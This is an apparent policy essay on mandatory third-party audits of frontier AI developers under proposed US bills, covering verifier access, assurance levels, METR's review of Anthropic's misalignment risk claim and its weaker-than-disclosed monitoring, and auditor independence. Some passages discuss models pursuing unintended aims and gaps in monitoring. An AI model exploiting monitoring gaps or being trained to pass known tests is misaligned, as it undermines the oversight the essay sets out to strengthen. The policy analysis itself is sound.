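Proposals in Congress differ on who should examine models before the government decides whether to block them. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on private "independent verification organizations", as Hashim and colleagues note. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that private specialists have more expertise and capacity. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on a developer's fees, but they would answer to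 an administration that may want domestic companies to win.

Some developers have asked for outside examination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the leading companies. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Congress in September for common rules on independent assessment. Both companies can afford audits that a smaller competitor might struggle to pay for, so their support is partly self-interested.

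IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes independent audits as the main feature that sets Illinois's SB 315 apart from the laws in California and New York. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 813 describes a commission that would set standards for AI auditors and could suspend their registration.

### The audit terms of the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, provides for two kinds of audit. Every large developer must hire a third party each year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. Alder, the imaginary company with $300 million in revenue, would need only this audit. It could pass with a weak framework as long as it followed it.

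A "very large" developer must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. A developer is "very large" if it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. The verifier must report at least every six months and examine how the company uses its models internally. If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to send the government and the developer a supplemental report.

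The yearly auditor and the licensed verifier can both demand access to the records, systems and staff they reasonably need. But the developer can require the yearly auditor to work on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. Any restrictions the developer places on a licensed verifier must be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier must describe any that materially limited the work.

These terms would give auditors far more access than most outsiders have now, but they would take time to work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the market for verifiers would take years to set up, while the July bill would override state laws immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, warned that third-party audits depend on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. Licensing rules that require auditors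 to be independent and competent would not create those methods.

### What an audit can promise

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell a limited audit from a thorough one. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for every company whose models are no more than a year behind the leaders. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach this level soon.

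Only a level 4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A level 1 audit therefore shares a weakness with the approval of Volkswagen's diesels, which depended partly on what Volkswagen chose to disclose.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A finding that depends on a particular filter would expire if the company switched the filter off. This approach avoids a strict version lock, because other changes could leave the finding in force, but it requires continuous monitoring.

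Several contributors work for organizations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from the plan. They do propose limits on auditors, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this claim on 20 October.

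METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

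A pass-or-fail certificate would have hidden most of this. "Low risk" would have been an accurate summary of METR's conclusion, but readers would not have learned that it might no longer hold as soon as the models improved. People who read only the public report would also have overestimated the monitoring. METR could correct that impression because Anthropic let it see the withheld examples and publish its opinion of them, and Anthropic deserves some credit for that.

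### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

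The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts do not settle who is right, and the dispute did not arise from a certification rule. But it shows that a right to interview staff is of little use if employees do not know what they may say. A law could name the people and channels through which employees may give auditors confidential material, and forbid retaliation against employees who use them. Such a rule would protect both the staff and the company, which would face less risk of careless disclosure.

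### Could official audits crowd out other checks?

The US government does not yet license AI auditors, so much of the concern about official audits is prediction. But some of the problems already exist in voluntary testing, and others are well documented in older industries.

Accreditation could shut out researchers who do not have it. A developer that must host a licensed verifier may decide it has no time for anyone else, and a small group that studies only biological risks might never qualify for a licence. Nobody has observed this in AI. The July FRONTIER Act doesn't stop unlicensed researchers from testing public products, and it lets a licensed verifier subcontract work to specialists. But a subcontractor must accept the same confidentiality rules as the verifier, so a group that joins an official audit may lose some freedom to publish.

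Confidentiality terms already limit what auditors can publish about AI models. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence an assessment's timing, its scope and what becomes public. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it see some of the model's reasoning and answered questions about the model's training. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report, a condition that METR said did not apply to its other published reports. Certification didn't create this arrangement, but a certification law that copied it would make it harder to change.

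The best evidence about fees comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the true share was 59 percent. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

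The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered. AI companies also face more press attention than a factory in Gujarat. But the July FRONTIER Act leaves the choice of auditor with the developer, as in the old system. It forbids financial ties and, for the yearly audit, payment that depends on the result. These rules don't remove an auditor's wish to be hired again. Under a stronger rule in the bill, licensed verifiers can lose their licence if they approve a developer whose safeguards turn out to be inadequate. Congress's audit office would also report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent. It is uncertain whether the government would ever revoke a licence, since Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost one under the older security schemes.

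Security rules could also weaken an audit. An expert who can't take notes or copy files may be unable to reproduce a finding or show it to a colleague. Developers have good reason for such rules, because they must protect the model's weights from theft. No record yet exists of how developers would use the powers in the FRONTIER Act, so this harm is also a prediction, though it is easy to foresee.

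A company might use its certificate to dismiss an outsider's findings. Banks did this when customers disputed transactions on certified PIN terminals. No AI developer yet has a certificate under any of these bills. The July FRONTIER Act would make the tactic somewhat harder. An outsider who found a serious flaw could send it to the verifier, who would have to submit a supplemental report if the flaw invalidated an earlier finding. However, the bill's audit rules do not require the verifier to answer the outsider.

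### Protecting researchers without a licence

Many companies' terms of use forbid getting around a model's safeguards, and independent researchers who try can face lawsuits or lose their accounts. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour to stop companies from suing researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and a technical safe harbour to stop companies from closing those researchers' accounts.

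In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused a copyright exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI, although earlier rulings had helped researchers who study medical devices and cars. The Copyright Office had concluded that the main obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption would not change. Researchers therefore need a promise from the companies or a new law.

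Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not misusing personal data or creating a serious danger to the public. They also promise not to delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except in special circumstances. But the code is voluntary, and these promises are most useful to evaluators who already have access from a company.

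Brundage and colleagues favour a narrower safe harbour that would protect auditors and researchers only if they followed established good practice. This would discourage reckless testing, but it could also bring back the problem with accreditation if holding a licence were the only way to prove good practice. The July FRONTIER Act comes close to this. It shields licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, unless someone proves that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Unlicensed researchers get no similar protection, even though they would usually have less money for lawyers.

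Other proposals would let auditors test a model without seeing its weights. An auditor could send test questions to a secure processor that also holds the developer's weights, and the processor would run the test and release only the score. The developer would not see the questions, so it couldn't train its model to pass them. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using a small public model as a stand-in. The method works better for tests planned in advance than for open-ended investigations, because an auditor who doesn't know what to look for needs to see the model's answers and try new ideas. A developer with physical access to the server might also defeat the processor's protection, as TEE.fail showed.

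### What an auditor can safely publish

There is a good case for mandatory audits, even if most of the evidence stays private. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, notes that independent groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". A company can end that access whenever it likes. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations argued that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow. A law that lets a few licensed verifiers see training records and internal use would give them much more access without directly reducing anyone else's.

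Some evidence is also dangerous to publish. A report that lists the questions a model answered while helping to design a pathogen would give readers instructions. A detailed account of what a company's monitoring misses could help attackers, and later models might learn from it if it ended up in their training data.

These reasons justify withholding particular details, but most of what a reader needs in order to judge an audit is harmless. The auditors of Alder's model could publish all of this:

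| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The hosted model, its filters and its use by Alder's own engineers, from March to May |
| Version | Dated hashes of the weights, system prompt and filters |
| Access | Ten days with the weights on Alder's premises, without permission to copy files |
| Limits | Alder did not provide records from the last month of training |
| Payment | Alder chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee |
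| Finding | Safeguards adequate for the hosted service; risk of publishing the weights not assessed |
| Dissent | One of five auditors thought the monitoring too weak to support this finding |

The entries on limits and dissent matter most, because they are the ones a company would most like to remove. A hospital considering the model would learn from them that it should ask Alder about its training records and monitoring.

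The July FRONTIER Act would achieve part of this. A licensed verifier's report must cover its scope, methods, access and limits. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and must describe and justify each redaction. But the bill does not require the report to include dissent, and it allows redactions to protect a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could hide the kind of weak monitoring that METR noticed at Anthropic. Only federal officials and participating state attorneys general can ask for a review of a redaction, and nobody can obtain the reports from the government under the Freedom of Information Act.

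Congress could fix these problems without exposing anything dangerous. It could bar developers from redacting the sections on access, limits and dissent, and let researchers and journalists challenge other redactions before an official who has read the full report. It could also require the auditor to publish a hash of the unredacted report on the day it is finished. If a court or a later government released the full text, anyone could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it.
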